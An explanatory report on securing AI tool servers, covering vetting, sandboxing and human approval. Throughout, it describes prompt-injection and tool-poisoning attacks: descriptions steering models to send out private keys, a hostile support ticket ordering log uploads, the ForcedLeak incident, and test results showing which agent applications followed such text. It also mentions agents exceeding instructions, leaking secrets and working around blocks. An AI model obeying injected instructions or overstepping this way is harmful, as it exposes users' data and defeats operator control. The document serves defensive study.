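# Vetting, sandboxing and enforced human approval for AI tool servers

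## What a tool server is and how it can cause harm

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent functions it can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and acts on other systems along the way. The model only produces text, so a separate program, the agent application, runs the model, finds function calls in its output and passes them to the server.

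Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a data source. With MCP, one server can work with any application that supports the protocol. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support a month later. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had co-founded. By July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits. This is the project's own figure, and it is a poor guide to the number of users because downloads include automated installations.

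The project published the figure along with the largest revision of the protocol since its launch. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP began as a way for one application to talk to one process on the same computer, and it was a poor fit for large web services. An application had to open a session before calling a remote server, and the session could tie it to one copy of that server. The version dated 2026-07-28 removes sessions. Every request now carries the protocol version and the application's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. As a by-product, the name of the tool now travels in an HTTP header. This matters for security because a gateway between the application and the server can read the name and refuse the call without unpacking the message. Servers must reject a request whose header and body don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol post on the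 release candidate.

A model that can call functions can do damage with them, and operators have three main controls against this. They can vet a server by checking it before and after they admit it. They can run it in a sandbox, which limits what a process can reach. They can also add an enforced interrupt, where code outside the model halts the workflow until an authorised person approves or refuses. Each control acts at a different point on the path of a call.

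### One call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the official page on the subject, uses a weather service as its worked example. The agent application first sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns one entry per tool. The entry in the example contains a name (`get_weather`), a short sentence on what the tool does, and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. Here the only argument is a required text field for a city or zip code. The name, text and schema together make up the tool description. The reply also specifies how long the application may reuse the list before requesting it again, which is five minutes in the example.

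The application then puts the descriptions into the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces any output. The context also contains the user's request, the application's own instructions and the results of earlier calls. The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a sentence that a server's author wrote.

If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model responds with a proposed call containing the tool's name and the argument `New York`. Nothing has happened outside the application yet. The proposal is data in the application's memory, and ordinary code can inspect, hold or discard it. MCP's designers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can choose which tool to call and when, without the user specifying either.

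If the application allows the proposal, it sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name and the argument. The server runs its code and returns a result containing the weather (72°F, partly cloudy) and a flag showing that the call did not fail. If the server needs more input, it can request it instead, and the application then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. When a call fails because of a bad argument, the application normally passes the error message to the model, which can correct the argument and try again.

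Last, the application adds the result to the context. The model reads it and either answers the user or proposes another call, which restarts the loop. A server's text reaches the model twice, first as a description and later as a result. The description arrives even if the model never calls the tool.

Less information flows the other way, from the application to the servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the application keeps a separate connection to each server and holds the full conversation itself, so the weather service receives the words "New York" but none of the user's mail. This separation is useful, but text from all the servers is combined in the model's context, so a sentence from one server can lead the model to call a tool on another.

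### Local and remote servers

A tool server can run on the user's own computer or on someone else's, and the risks differ. A local server follows the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* specification. The agent application starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it, one per line, over standard input and output. The server needs no network address or password.

A local server runs with the user's rights, so unless someone restricts it, it can open whatever the application that started it can open. A local weather server doesn't need to read any files, yet it could read the user's documents and the private keys they use to log in to other machines. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the project's guidance for developers, warns that an attacker who controls a local server can run any command with the application's privileges, and that a bug in a legitimate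 server could destroy data beyond recovery. The application's configuration also contains the command that launches the server. An attacker who supplies that command can append a second one that uploads a private key before the server has answered its first request.

A remote server receives each message as an HTTP request to a web address. Its code runs on the operator's machine and cannot open files on the user's machine. It works with the arguments that the application sends and whatever the user's account on the service contains, which may be a lot for a mail or document service. The user cannot inspect the code or tell whether it has changed. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server controls the tool list at all times and can change a tool's description at will. The July 2026 version of the protocol forbids a list that varies from one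 connection to the next, but the list may still change over time and with the caller's credentials, and a dishonest operator can ignore the rule.

A "local" tool server runs on the user's computer but can still use the network. A local tool server for email, for example, has to contact a mail provider and can contact other addresses too. Neither local nor remote servers are safer in every respect. A local server puts the user's machine at risk, but its code is there for somebody to examine. A remote server avoids that risk to the machine, but its code is hidden from the user. A sandbox on the user's computer can confine only a local server. With a remote server, the user can only limit what the application sends and what the account permits.

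### Five sources of harm

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) distinguishes three adversaries: outsiders who plant text in data that the agent reads, suppliers of compromised servers, and the agent itself when it oversteps its role. For choosing a defence, it helps to expand these into five sources of harm, because a supplier can do harm through code or through tool descriptions, and a well-meant server can be faulty. All three researchers work for companies that sell security or governance products. They argue from incidents and demonstrations, which establish that these harms can happen but not how often.

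The simplest case is a malicious server. Errico and colleagues cite an unofficial server for Postmark, an email-sending service, that blind-copied the attackers on every message it sent. The messages still reached their intended recipients, so the user had no reason to be suspicious. The copying was also invisible to the model because it happened in the server's code, which never enters the model's context.

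An honest server can do similar damage through a security flaw. A bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management service, exposed customers' data to other customers without any attack. Attackers can exploit other flaws, such as when a server builds an operating-system command from an argument it receives. The server may also run any command contained in that argument, so Red Hat advises developers to clean such data before using it. The model supplies the argument and reads text from outside, so an attacker may be able to exploit this kind of flaw without ever contacting the server. Programs that connect to servers can also have flaws. Errico and colleagues mention `mcp-remote`, a program with more than 437,000 downloads, which had a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the machine of anyone who connected to it.

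The next two sources of harm work through language. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content the model reads to steer it away from the user's task. When the instructions are in a tool description, the attack is called tool poisoning. Schneider describes a remote server that first offers a harmless description, gets the user's consent, and later substitutes a description containing new instructions. The application loads the new text without asking the user again, and the model follows it and sends out the user's private key through normal-looking tool calls. A review of the server's code may find nothing wrong, because the harmful part is plain English. A sandbox around the server does not stop the attack either, because the text arrives through the channel the server legitimately uses, and the model may then read the key with another tool.

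Prompt injection can also come through a legitimate tool that returns hostile content. In an example from Errico and colleagues, a customer claims in a support ticket that, to debug the problem, the agent must collect all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to an address the customer gives. The ticketing server works correctly and returns what the customer wrote. The danger comes from what else the agent can do. An attack like this needs a place where the attacker can write, a store of private data, and a way to send the data out. An agent with several servers often has all three. The attacker can access only the first, and the agent reads the private data and uploads it.

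Finally, an agent can exceed its instructions even without an attacker. Errico and colleagues describe agents that expose secrets while debugging, or use a high-privilege tool when a weaker one would do. An agent may also work around a deliberate block on an operation. Every call in these cases is well formed, and each server executes its calls correctly. Recognising the harm requires information about what the user wanted, which is not available to the server or the protocol. The category is persuasive, though their paper supports it more by argument than by measurements of agent behaviour.

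### What the protocol leaves to the agent application

MCP standardises how an application asks for tools, what a call and its result look like, how errors are returned and, for remote servers, how a user can log in. It does not determine whether a given call should take place. The Model Context Protocol overview warns that tools amount to "arbitrary code execution" and that MCP itself "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It makes the agent application responsible for controlling connections, applying security policy and obtaining the user's consent. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

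*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes the gaps this leaves. The first gap concerns whether an application may use a server at all. An encrypted web connection proves that the application has reached the address it asked for, and a login proves to the server who the user is, but neither shows that the server is an acceptable supplier of tools. An attacker can obtain a valid certificate for his own domain. MCP also has no field for how sensitive the data crossing the connection may be, and no standard record of who admitted a server and when. In addition, the server writes its own tool list, which a typical application passes to the model whole. Metere wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server, and saw that the obvious way of connecting would give the model every tool the server offered, including one for deleting every message if the server listed one.

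Metere works for Enclawed, which ships the signed-admission scheme he proposes as a remedy, so he has an interest in making the gap look wide. The official documents support his main point, and he regards the omissions as a choice of scope, not mistakes.

The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. The claim in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, that the specification contains no normative security requirements is therefore too strong. But these duties fall on the server, whose honesty or competence is in doubt, and an application cannot verify from the messages alone that a server has met them. Compliance looks patchy. Errico and colleagues report that the security firm Knostic found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication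 switched on.

Two agent applications can both implement MCP's messages correctly and still differ greatly in safety. One might ask its user to approve each new server and each consequential call, while another might connect to every server in its configuration file and run unattended. A buyer can expect a product that supports MCP to work with other MCP products, but can conclude very little about its safety.

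### Where the three controls act

Vetting happens before the agent application connects the model to a server. A reviewer can read a local server's code without running it, and can request the tool list from a local or remote server without showing it to a model, so a poisoned description does no harm during the review. Because code and descriptions can change afterwards, the operator has to record what they admitted and compare it with what the server later presents.

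The sandbox restricts what a server can do while it runs. For a local server, it has to be in place before the launch command runs, because that command may itself be the attack, and it stays in place while the server handles calls. It limits which files the process can open and, with egress control, which addresses it can send data to. These limits apply whether the server is malicious or broken.

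The enforced interrupt belongs between the model's proposal and the application's `tools/call` request, the last point at which a person can refuse the call with nothing to undo. Of the three controls, only this one deals with the particular call, so it is best placed to catch an agent that misuses a sound tool, whether a hostile ticket misled it or it overstepped on its own. However, the person sees only the proposal. Someone approving each message to the Postmark server would have seen the right recipient and the right text, because the server added the extra copy afterwards.

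## Checking a tool server before it is installed

To vet a tool server, a reviewer checks who published it, reads the code and its dependencies, reads the tool descriptions, compares the server's privileges with its stated purpose, and runs it on fake data. The quicker checks come first. Looking up a publisher takes minutes, so a reviewer who finds that the publisher's name is false can stop before preparing a machine for the trial run. The reviewer usually cannot read a remote server's code, because the operator does not share it, so the other steps matter more.

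### The publisher and the package name

The reviewer first checks who publishes the server and whether the package is the one they meant to install. The best place to start is the website of the service the server connects to. If the company's documentation links to a package, the reviewer can follow the link and compare the owner and full name with those of the package they are about to install. A server fails if it claims to come from a company that does not acknowledge it. An unofficial server may still be sound, but the reviewer is then trusting an unknown developer and should not count the company's reputation in the server's favour. The server that blind-copied attackers on mail sent through Postmark was unofficial.

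Similar names are common even without an attack. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 listings from six registries in June and July 2025. On npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by additions such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages belonged to different developers. Most of these are probably honest projects for the same service, but a user can't reliably choose between them by name.

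Someone other than the developer can also take over a correct name. Nearly all listings outside npm and Smithery, a registry that stores servers itself, link to a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. When a developer deletes a GitHub account, the name becomes available after 90 days, and whoever registers it can recreate the repository at the old address. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in four registries, and in 212 cases anyone could have claimed the account name. Developers had renamed another 304 accounts. GitHub forwards the old link to the renamed account until somebody registers the old name and recreates the repository, after which the link leads to that person's code. A reviewer should fail a listing with a dead or redirected link until the developer confirms the new address.

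None of this shows who is using an account. In 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so, a large public registry, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted in by mistake. Five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token may have been able to change the developer's server under the developer's name.

### What a registry listing proves

A registry is a catalogue where people and applications look up servers. The official one, the MCP Registry, is still in preview. It stores only metadata, such as a server's name and where to download or reach it, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The code stays in a package registry, such as npm or Python's PyPI, or on the operator's machine.

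A developer has to prove control of a name to publish an entry under it, and Model Context Protocol accepts three kinds of proof. A developer who logs in through GitHub may use names that begin with `io.github.` and the account name. A developer with a web domain may use it in reverse order, such as `com.example`, after placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. Previously, any member could do so and could therefore overwrite the organisation's servers.

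The registry also checks that a server's name and package belong together, using the methods described in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*. An npm package must include the server's registry name in its metadata, so nobody can list another person's package as their own without the author's cooperation. The check is weaker for MCPB bundles, which are ready-to-install archives. The publisher must supply a hash (a fingerprint of the file), but the registry leaves it to the agent application to compare the hash with the file.

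A bug can defeat these checks. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in versions of the registry software before 1.7.9. It affected container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. If the site storing an image rejected the registry's request because it had received too many, the registry skipped the comparison and accepted the entry. A publisher could then attach their name to an image they did not control.

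A registry listing proves that the publisher controlled a GitHub account or a domain when they made the entry, and usually that the package's author agreed to the name. An attacker can pass the first check with an account that has a misleading name, so SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, a post by a company that sells software supply-chain security, still counts look-alike names as a problem. The publisher writes the rest of the entry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) described as self-reported when it launched the registry.

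Nobody at the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry reviews a server's code before listing it. Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but not servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. They tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but normally leave the metadata available, so a catalogue that copied the entry may still show it. The project leaves security scanning to the package registries and to catalogues that build on its data. This was deliberate from the beginning. In 2025 Socket, a security company, quoted a maintainer who postponed source-code scanning and defences against tool poisoning until after the first version.

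The project wants agent applications to use those downstream catalogues, which can add their own reviews, though their standards vary. Anthropic bars software in its directory from bypassing the model's safety measures or collecting more user data than it needs. Stacklok, a vendor with its own registry, combines automated checks with manual review and considers how many GitHub stars and maintainers a project has. Stars measure popularity, which is a poor substitute for reading the code, as the flaw in the popular `mcp-remote` showed.

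### Source code and dependencies

The reviewer should read the package that will run, because it can differ from the public repository. SafeDep reports that a compromised release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, installed a program that stole credentials. The malicious code was in the PyPI package but not in the project's GitHub source. The review should also cover dependencies like LiteLLM, because a library runs with the same rights as the server that loads it. The review applies only to the version the reviewer read, so the operator has to pin that version.

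The reviewer reads the code to trace what happens to each argument a tool accepts. A server fails if an argument can reach an operating-system command, a database query or a file path without being checked. It also fails if it contacts an address that its purpose does not explain, contains obfuscated code, or depends on a library with a known, relevant flaw.

Li and Gao built a program, MCPInspect, that automates part of this work. It first tests the repository link and checks whether a stranger could claim the account. It then downloads the code and runs Semgrep, which searches source code for dangerous patterns, using the default rules for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Next it finds the functions that the server offers as tools, traces the other files and functions they use, and checks whether any of Semgrep's findings are in that code. MCPInspect flagged a chart-drawing server that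 passes the chart specification straight to `eval`, a function that runs text as code, so anyone who can influence the specification the model sends can run a program on the machine.

MCPInspect flagged 377 servers on mcp.so, a rate that Li and Gao put at 4.44%. It flagged 833 across four registries, but that total adds the four counts together and may include some servers more than once. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the 377 by hand and found four false positives, so the precision, or share of alarms that were right, was 90.24%. With such a small sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. They counted an alarm as right if an argument reached the dangerous operation unchecked, which is reasonable but does not require a working attack.

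Li and Gao inspected only the servers that the program flagged, so they did not measure recall, the share of all vulnerable servers that it finds. They do note that it cannot extract tools that a server adds from a list while running. The 4.44% is therefore not an estimate of how many servers are vulnerable. The rates are also weak evidence for comparing registries. Li and Gao suggest that MCP Store's lower rate, 1.2%, reflects better vetting, but by their own counts MCP Store had the highest share of empty repositories and missing documentation.

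*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, reports a larger manual check of another scanner, its own, with much worse results. Researchers labelled 414 cases by hand, including 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Precision was 56% overall. It was 79% to 93% for flaws visible in a single line, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but 17% to 24% for flaws that depend on how the program later uses a value, such as a string that reaches a command shell. The labelling rules counted undecidable cases as false positives, which lowers these figures somewhat. Recall was high within the labelled sample, but nobody can calculate it for the whole population because the total number of flaws is unknown.

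Running the suspected attack helps with flaws that are hard to judge from the text. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) presents a tool that traces arguments through the code and then tries to confirm each finding on the running server. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without, it missed 10 of the vulnerable servers (7.7%) and raised no false alarms. Two existing scanners each missed about 64% or more of the vulnerable servers. The tool's developers ran this test themselves, and the ten misses involved kinds of flaw that the tool does not yet model, such as SQL injection, in which an argument changes a database query.

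### Tool descriptions and schemas

In the third step, the reviewer requests the tool list without connecting a model and reads every tool name, description and argument. A description should explain what the tool does and when to use it. It fails the review if it contains instructions to do something else, such as read a file first, ignore earlier instructions or conceal a step from the user. An argument with no clear purpose is also suspicious. In one of Li and Gao's test attacks, a tool that adds two numbers has an extra text field called `sidenote`, and the description tells the model to fill it with the user's private key.

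The reviewer needs to compare the new server's tool descriptions with those of the servers already in use. Li and Gao put a sentence in one tool's description that made the model change the recipient of an email sent through another server, even though the malicious tool never ran. Tool names can also collide. When two servers each offered a tool called `send_email`, the code editor Cursor called the one listed first in its configuration, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue.

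Most automated checks of descriptions search for suspicious wording. MCPInspect searches for combinations of synonyms for "ignore", "previous" and "instruction", and for labels that draw the model's attention, such as an "important" tag. It flagged 18 servers across the four registries, and most were deliberate demonstrations of the attack. One of the others told the model to use a second tool to remove an email from the inbox. The developer probably meant well, but the instruction could lead to a deletion the user never asked for. The low total may mean that poisoned descriptions are rare in public registries, or that attackers use words MCPInspect does not search for.

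*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on servers that the researchers had tampered with. The scanner ran offline with its ten sets of text-matching rules and saw only the servers' tool lists. It flagged 15.9% of 731 malicious runs and 16.3% of 1,140 others, so its alarms did not help distinguish malicious runs from the rest. It missed instructions that the researchers had paraphrased, and it could not have found changes made only in the code. Some of the apparent false alarms may have correctly detected tampering, since the study counts a run as malicious only if the tampering took effect. The researchers were promoting their own detectors, but the result is consistent with how text-matching rules work.

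Looser rules for flagging catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found this with skills, files of written instructions that an agent loads. Two scanners flagged about 1% or fewer of the harmless skills, but one caught only 2.5% of the malicious skills and the other caught none. A third caught 25.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on word frequencies caught 95.6% and flagged 62.4%, respectively. Skills are longer than tool descriptions, so the exact rates may not carry over, but in both cases the scanner has to tell a malicious instruction from an ordinary one.

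### What agent applications do with a poisoned description

If the reviewer misses a poisoned description, the agent application might still reject it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven applications in November 2025. The researchers connected each to a malicious server on an isolated machine and made a harmless request, such as adding 12 and 12. The four poisoned descriptions contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass on their contents, to log every tool call along with the user's words, to create a link that hid its real address, or to download and run a script. A result of "safe" means the attack failed, "partial" means it worked in part or with a warning or other limit, and "unsafe" means it succeeded undetected.

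| Application | Reading files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

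Sixteen of the 28 tests ended safely, but rarely because the application had checked the tool's description. Five of the seven applications did no static validation, which is an automatic check of the description before the model reads it. The other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had partial checks. The deceptive link failed in Gemini CLI and Claude Code because they run in a terminal, which does not display clickable links. In several other tests, the model refused to follow the instruction.

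The effect of the application is hard to separate from that of the model. Five of the applications ran Anthropic's Claude models, though one of them, Cline, also used another company's model. Cursor ran several models under its default setting, and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Claude Code and Claude Desktop both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and differed in two of the four tests, so the application makes some difference. But when Li and Gao tested Claude Desktop with the older Claude Sonnet 4, a poisoned description led it to misuse a built-in tool in all five trials. The newer model may account for much of Claude Desktop's better performance in Huang and colleagues' tests.

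Huang and colleagues recommend Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work, even though Cline downloaded and ran the remote script as long as the address did not look suspicious. The versions they tested are all almost a year old, so the table is a poor guide to which product is safest today. It is better evidence that a reviewer should not rely on the application to check descriptions.

### Privileges compared with the stated purpose

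The reviewer next lists everything the server requests or can do: the folders it opens, the addresses it contacts, the programs it starts, the account permissions it requests and the actions its tools offer. Each item needs a reason that follows from the server's stated purpose. A mail server that exists to summarise messages does not need a tool for deleting them. If a privilege has no such reason, the server fails the review unless the operator can remove it, for example by issuing a credential with narrower permissions.

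Privileges that are each reasonable can be dangerous together. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarises an analysis by Noma Security, a vendor, of hundreds of popular servers and skills. Half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data. A prompt injection needs all three to steal data. The "one in four" in the title refers to servers that can execute code, which is not in itself a flaw because some servers are meant to do so.

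Three of the four researchers who compared the applications also built `mcp-sec-audit`, which searches Python code and tool descriptions for signs of privileged operations (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026, *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*). For example, it counts a call that starts another program as command execution, and opening a file for writing as file writing. It adds up the weighted findings to give a risk score out of 100 and recommends restrictions, such as read-only access to the folders the server needs.

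The researchers ran their tool on 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of poisoned tools based on 45 real servers, and it detected 367 of them, or 74.7%. They also report 100% detection where the sample contained an explicit indicator of a capability, but this only confirms that the tool finds the patterns it searches for. The test included no harmless servers, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The tool rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk and the rest as medium. The researchers suggest that a development team could block any server rated critical, but this rule would have let every sample through.

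The audit measures how a tool performs on known bad examples, so it does not show how many real servers have more privileges than they need. A pattern search alone cannot determine whether a privilege is excessive, because that depends on the server's purpose. For example, file access is excessive for a weather server but necessary for a document server.

### A trial run on fake data

A trial run shows what the server does, which may differ from what its documentation or code suggests. The reviewer sets up a disposable machine with fake documents, a fake private key and a test account at the service, and records every file the server opens, every program it starts and every network connection it makes. Recording has to begin before installation because the installer itself can do harm. The reviewer then calls each tool with normal arguments, and then with hostile ones, such as a file name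 that points outside the permitted folder. A server fails if it opens the fake key, contacts an unexplained address or runs a command hidden in an argument.

A trial run may be the reviewer's only chance to observe how a remote server behaves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends one for remote tools from outside the company's reviewed directory. The reviewer cannot record file or program activity on the operator's machine, but can see what the agent application sends and receives, and can check the test account for changes that nobody requested.

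`mcp-sec-audit` automates the procedure for local servers. It runs the server in a container, a form of sandbox, sends hostile arguments to its tools, and records the resulting system calls through eBPF, a monitoring facility in the Linux kernel. Huang and colleagues tried it on nine servers built to be vulnerable. The trial run flagged all nine. The search through the code flagged only the two written in Python, because it did not support JavaScript, which the other seven used.

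The risk scores also suggest that the trial run flagged some servers for the wrong reason. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received exactly 60.7 points, although one had a misleading name, one had outdated dependencies and others returned malicious instructions. A misleading name leaves no trace in file or network activity. The tool was probably reacting to something that all JavaScript servers do when they start, and a test on harmless servers would have shown whether it flags those too. The researchers who tested Cisco's scanner saw a similar problem with a rule engine that scores recorded system calls. The engine raised too many alarms, whereas the scanner raised too few.

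A server can also behave normally throughout the trial and turn malicious only on a certain date, for a certain user, or when connected to a real account with something worth stealing. A simple log can miss malicious activity even when it happens during the trial. The Postmark server sent its extra copies as part of ordinary mail traffic, so a list of contacted addresses might have shown only the expected mail service. The reviewer would have had to read the outgoing messages to notice the additional recipient.

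### How many harmful servers a scanner lets through

An organisation that has to check many servers will probably start with an automated scanner. The results depend on the scanner's recall (the share of harmful servers it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless servers it flags). If a share *p* of *N* servers is harmful, a scanner with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* passes *Np*(1 − *r*) harmful servers and flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* harmless ones.

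In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 servers are harmful, and a scanner has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The scanner catches 16 harmful servers and misses the other 4. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 16 of its 65 alarms, or about 25%, are correct. The table adds an invented stricter scanner and, in the last row, the rates measured for Cisco's scanner. Those rates came from agent runs, not a survey of servers, so that row is only an illustration.

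| Scanner | Harmful, caught | Harmful, passed | Honest, flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 80% recall, 5% false positives | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Invented: 95% recall, 30% false positives | 19 | 1 | 294 | 6% |
| Cisco's scanner: 15.9% recall, 16.3% false positives | 3 | 17 | 160 | 2% |

In the last row, 2% of the flagged servers are harmful, the same share a reviewer would find by picking servers at random. The stricter scanner misses only one harmful server, but somebody has to examine 313 alarms to find the 19 harmful servers among them, and a tired reviewer may start approving flagged servers without checking them.

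The first scanner is still worth having. An organisation that installs 20 of the 1,000 servers at random has about a one in three chance of installing at least one harmful server. If it chooses only from servers the scanner passed, the chance falls to about one in twelve. If a second scanner had the same rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, adding it would cut the number of harmful servers passed from four to about one and raise the number of honest servers flagged to about 96. But two scanners that search for similar words will tend to miss the same attacks, so all four harmful servers may still get through.

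A scanner's precision also depends on the share of servers that are harmful. If 200 of the 1,000 servers in the example were harmful, 80% of the first scanner's alarms would be correct instead of 25%, with no change to the scanner. MCPInspect's precision of 90.24% indicates how much time reviewers would waste on false alarms for servers like those on mcp.so, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerable servers the tool missed. *VIPER-MCP* reports no false alarms on 130 servers, but the true rate could still be about 2%, which would mean around 20 false alarms among the 980 honest servers in the example.

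### Why audited code can return unsafe data

A server can pass all five steps and still bring hostile text into the model's context on its next call. The audit covers the server's code, but other people write the data it fetches, often after the audit is over. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then, working correctly, loads a README (a project's introductory file) in which an attacker has placed instructions. A simple filter would not solve the problem, since a README normally contains instructions, and those for installing a program may look much like an attack.

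Help Net Security describes an incident known as ForcedLeak, in which an attacker entered instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. The text became a customer record at Salesforce. When an employee asked the company's agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, looking up sensitive data and sending it out through the address of an image. An audit of the code that fetched the record could not have found those instructions.

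Text in a tool result can be at least as persuasive to a model as a poisoned description. Li and Gao tested ten combinations of application and model with a false error message claiming that a required argument was missing. In every combination, the message led the model to misuse one of the application's built-in tools in at least 80% of trials. With poisoned descriptions, the rate ranged from 20% to 100%. They ran only five trials per combination. They also used a malicious server, but a model cannot reliably distinguish text written by the server's author from text written by a stranger.

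A reviewer can at least record which tools return text that outsiders can write, such as those that read incoming mail, support tickets or web pages. The operator can then avoid combining them with tools that read private data and send it elsewhere. Anthropic also routes tool calls in two of its products through proxies that can inspect a result before the model reads it, and suggests using a small, fast model for the inspection. Inspection adds delay and does not catch everything, but Anthropic prefers it to checking the logs afterwards, because once a poisoned result has led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

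## Admitting a server and detecting later changes

Admission is the recorded decision that an agent application may connect to a given server and call given tools on it. The decision is based on what the reviewer saw, but the server can change after the review. The operator therefore has to tie the approval to the reviewed program and tool descriptions, so that it does not carry over to new versions of either.

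### Why a sound review expires

A local server changes when its package does. Many launch commands use `npx`, a program that downloads a package from npm and runs it. If the command contains only the package's name, a fresh download gets the latest published version, which may be newer than the one the reviewer read, even though the user's configuration hasn't changed. Specifying an exact server version helps, but the server may accept a range of versions for each library it depends on, and a later installation can pick newer ones.

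A user cannot pin a remote server to a version, and Anthropic warns that a decision to trust the server at installation may not apply later.

The tool list can change too, whether the server is local or remote. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends, but does not require, that servers which support change notices send one when the list changes, and the notice goes only to applications that have subscribed. A dishonest server can send no notice, and the application will then load the new list the next time its stored copy goes stale, perhaps in the middle of a conversation and without anyone installing anything.

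A review can miss tools even when nothing has changed, because the tool list can depend on the caller's credentials. A reviewer with a restricted test account may see fewer tools than an administrator will see later.

The Model Context Protocol does not specify what an application should do when a tool changes, so for now each agent application sets its own rule. The protocol's Security Interest Group is still discussing whether to treat such a change as a new version, a reason to seek approval again or a security incident.

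### Consent to the launch command

For a local server, the launch command needs approval first. Some applications offer one-click installation, in which a link supplies the command and the application adds it to the configuration. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) sets out rules for this case. It is SEP-1024 in the protocol's series of change proposals and now has final status.

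Under SEP-1024, the application must show the exact command with all its arguments, without shortening it, because a narrow window could cut off a second, harmful command at the end. The application must also warn that running the command may be dangerous, offer a way to cancel, and wait for the user to approve it by an action such as clicking a button.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance repeats these requirements. It also recommends that applications highlight risky elements such as `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), warn when a command touches the user's home directory or login keys, and start the server in a sandbox with few privileges. An application can skip these recommendations and still comply.

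SEP-1024 covers only one-click installation. Servers that users have already installed are unaffected, and its wording does not cover commands that users paste in by hand or that arrive in a project's files. Delimarsky also acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, and that a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate.

Another weakness is that the command identifies a program without fixing its contents. Approving `npx example-server` approves only a name, but adding a version number, as in `npx example-server@1.2.3`, at least limits the approval to a single release. The application should store the full text of the approved command and ask again if any of it changes. If it stores only a "yes" next to the server's name, anyone who can edit the configuration can replace the command and keep the approval.

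### The dispute over launch commands

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argued that asking the user was not enough. It described a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the official software kits for building MCP applications. When an application uses one of these kits to start a local server, the kit runs whatever command it receives.

The researchers came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a program that lets users connect a custom local server by supplying a command and its arguments. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any operating-system command entered there ran on the machine hosting the program. If the command did not start a working MCP server, the user got an error message, but the command had already run. The researchers first suspected a library from LangChain, which makes software for building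 agents, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code.

OX Security reports running commands on six live platforms and lists ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable and cites more than 150 million downloads. These are the company's own figures, and it sells a product that detects the pattern. Downloads are a poor measure of the danger, since an installation is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command it runs. The demonstrations on live platforms are much stronger evidence, because they show that several developers had let outsiders influence that command.

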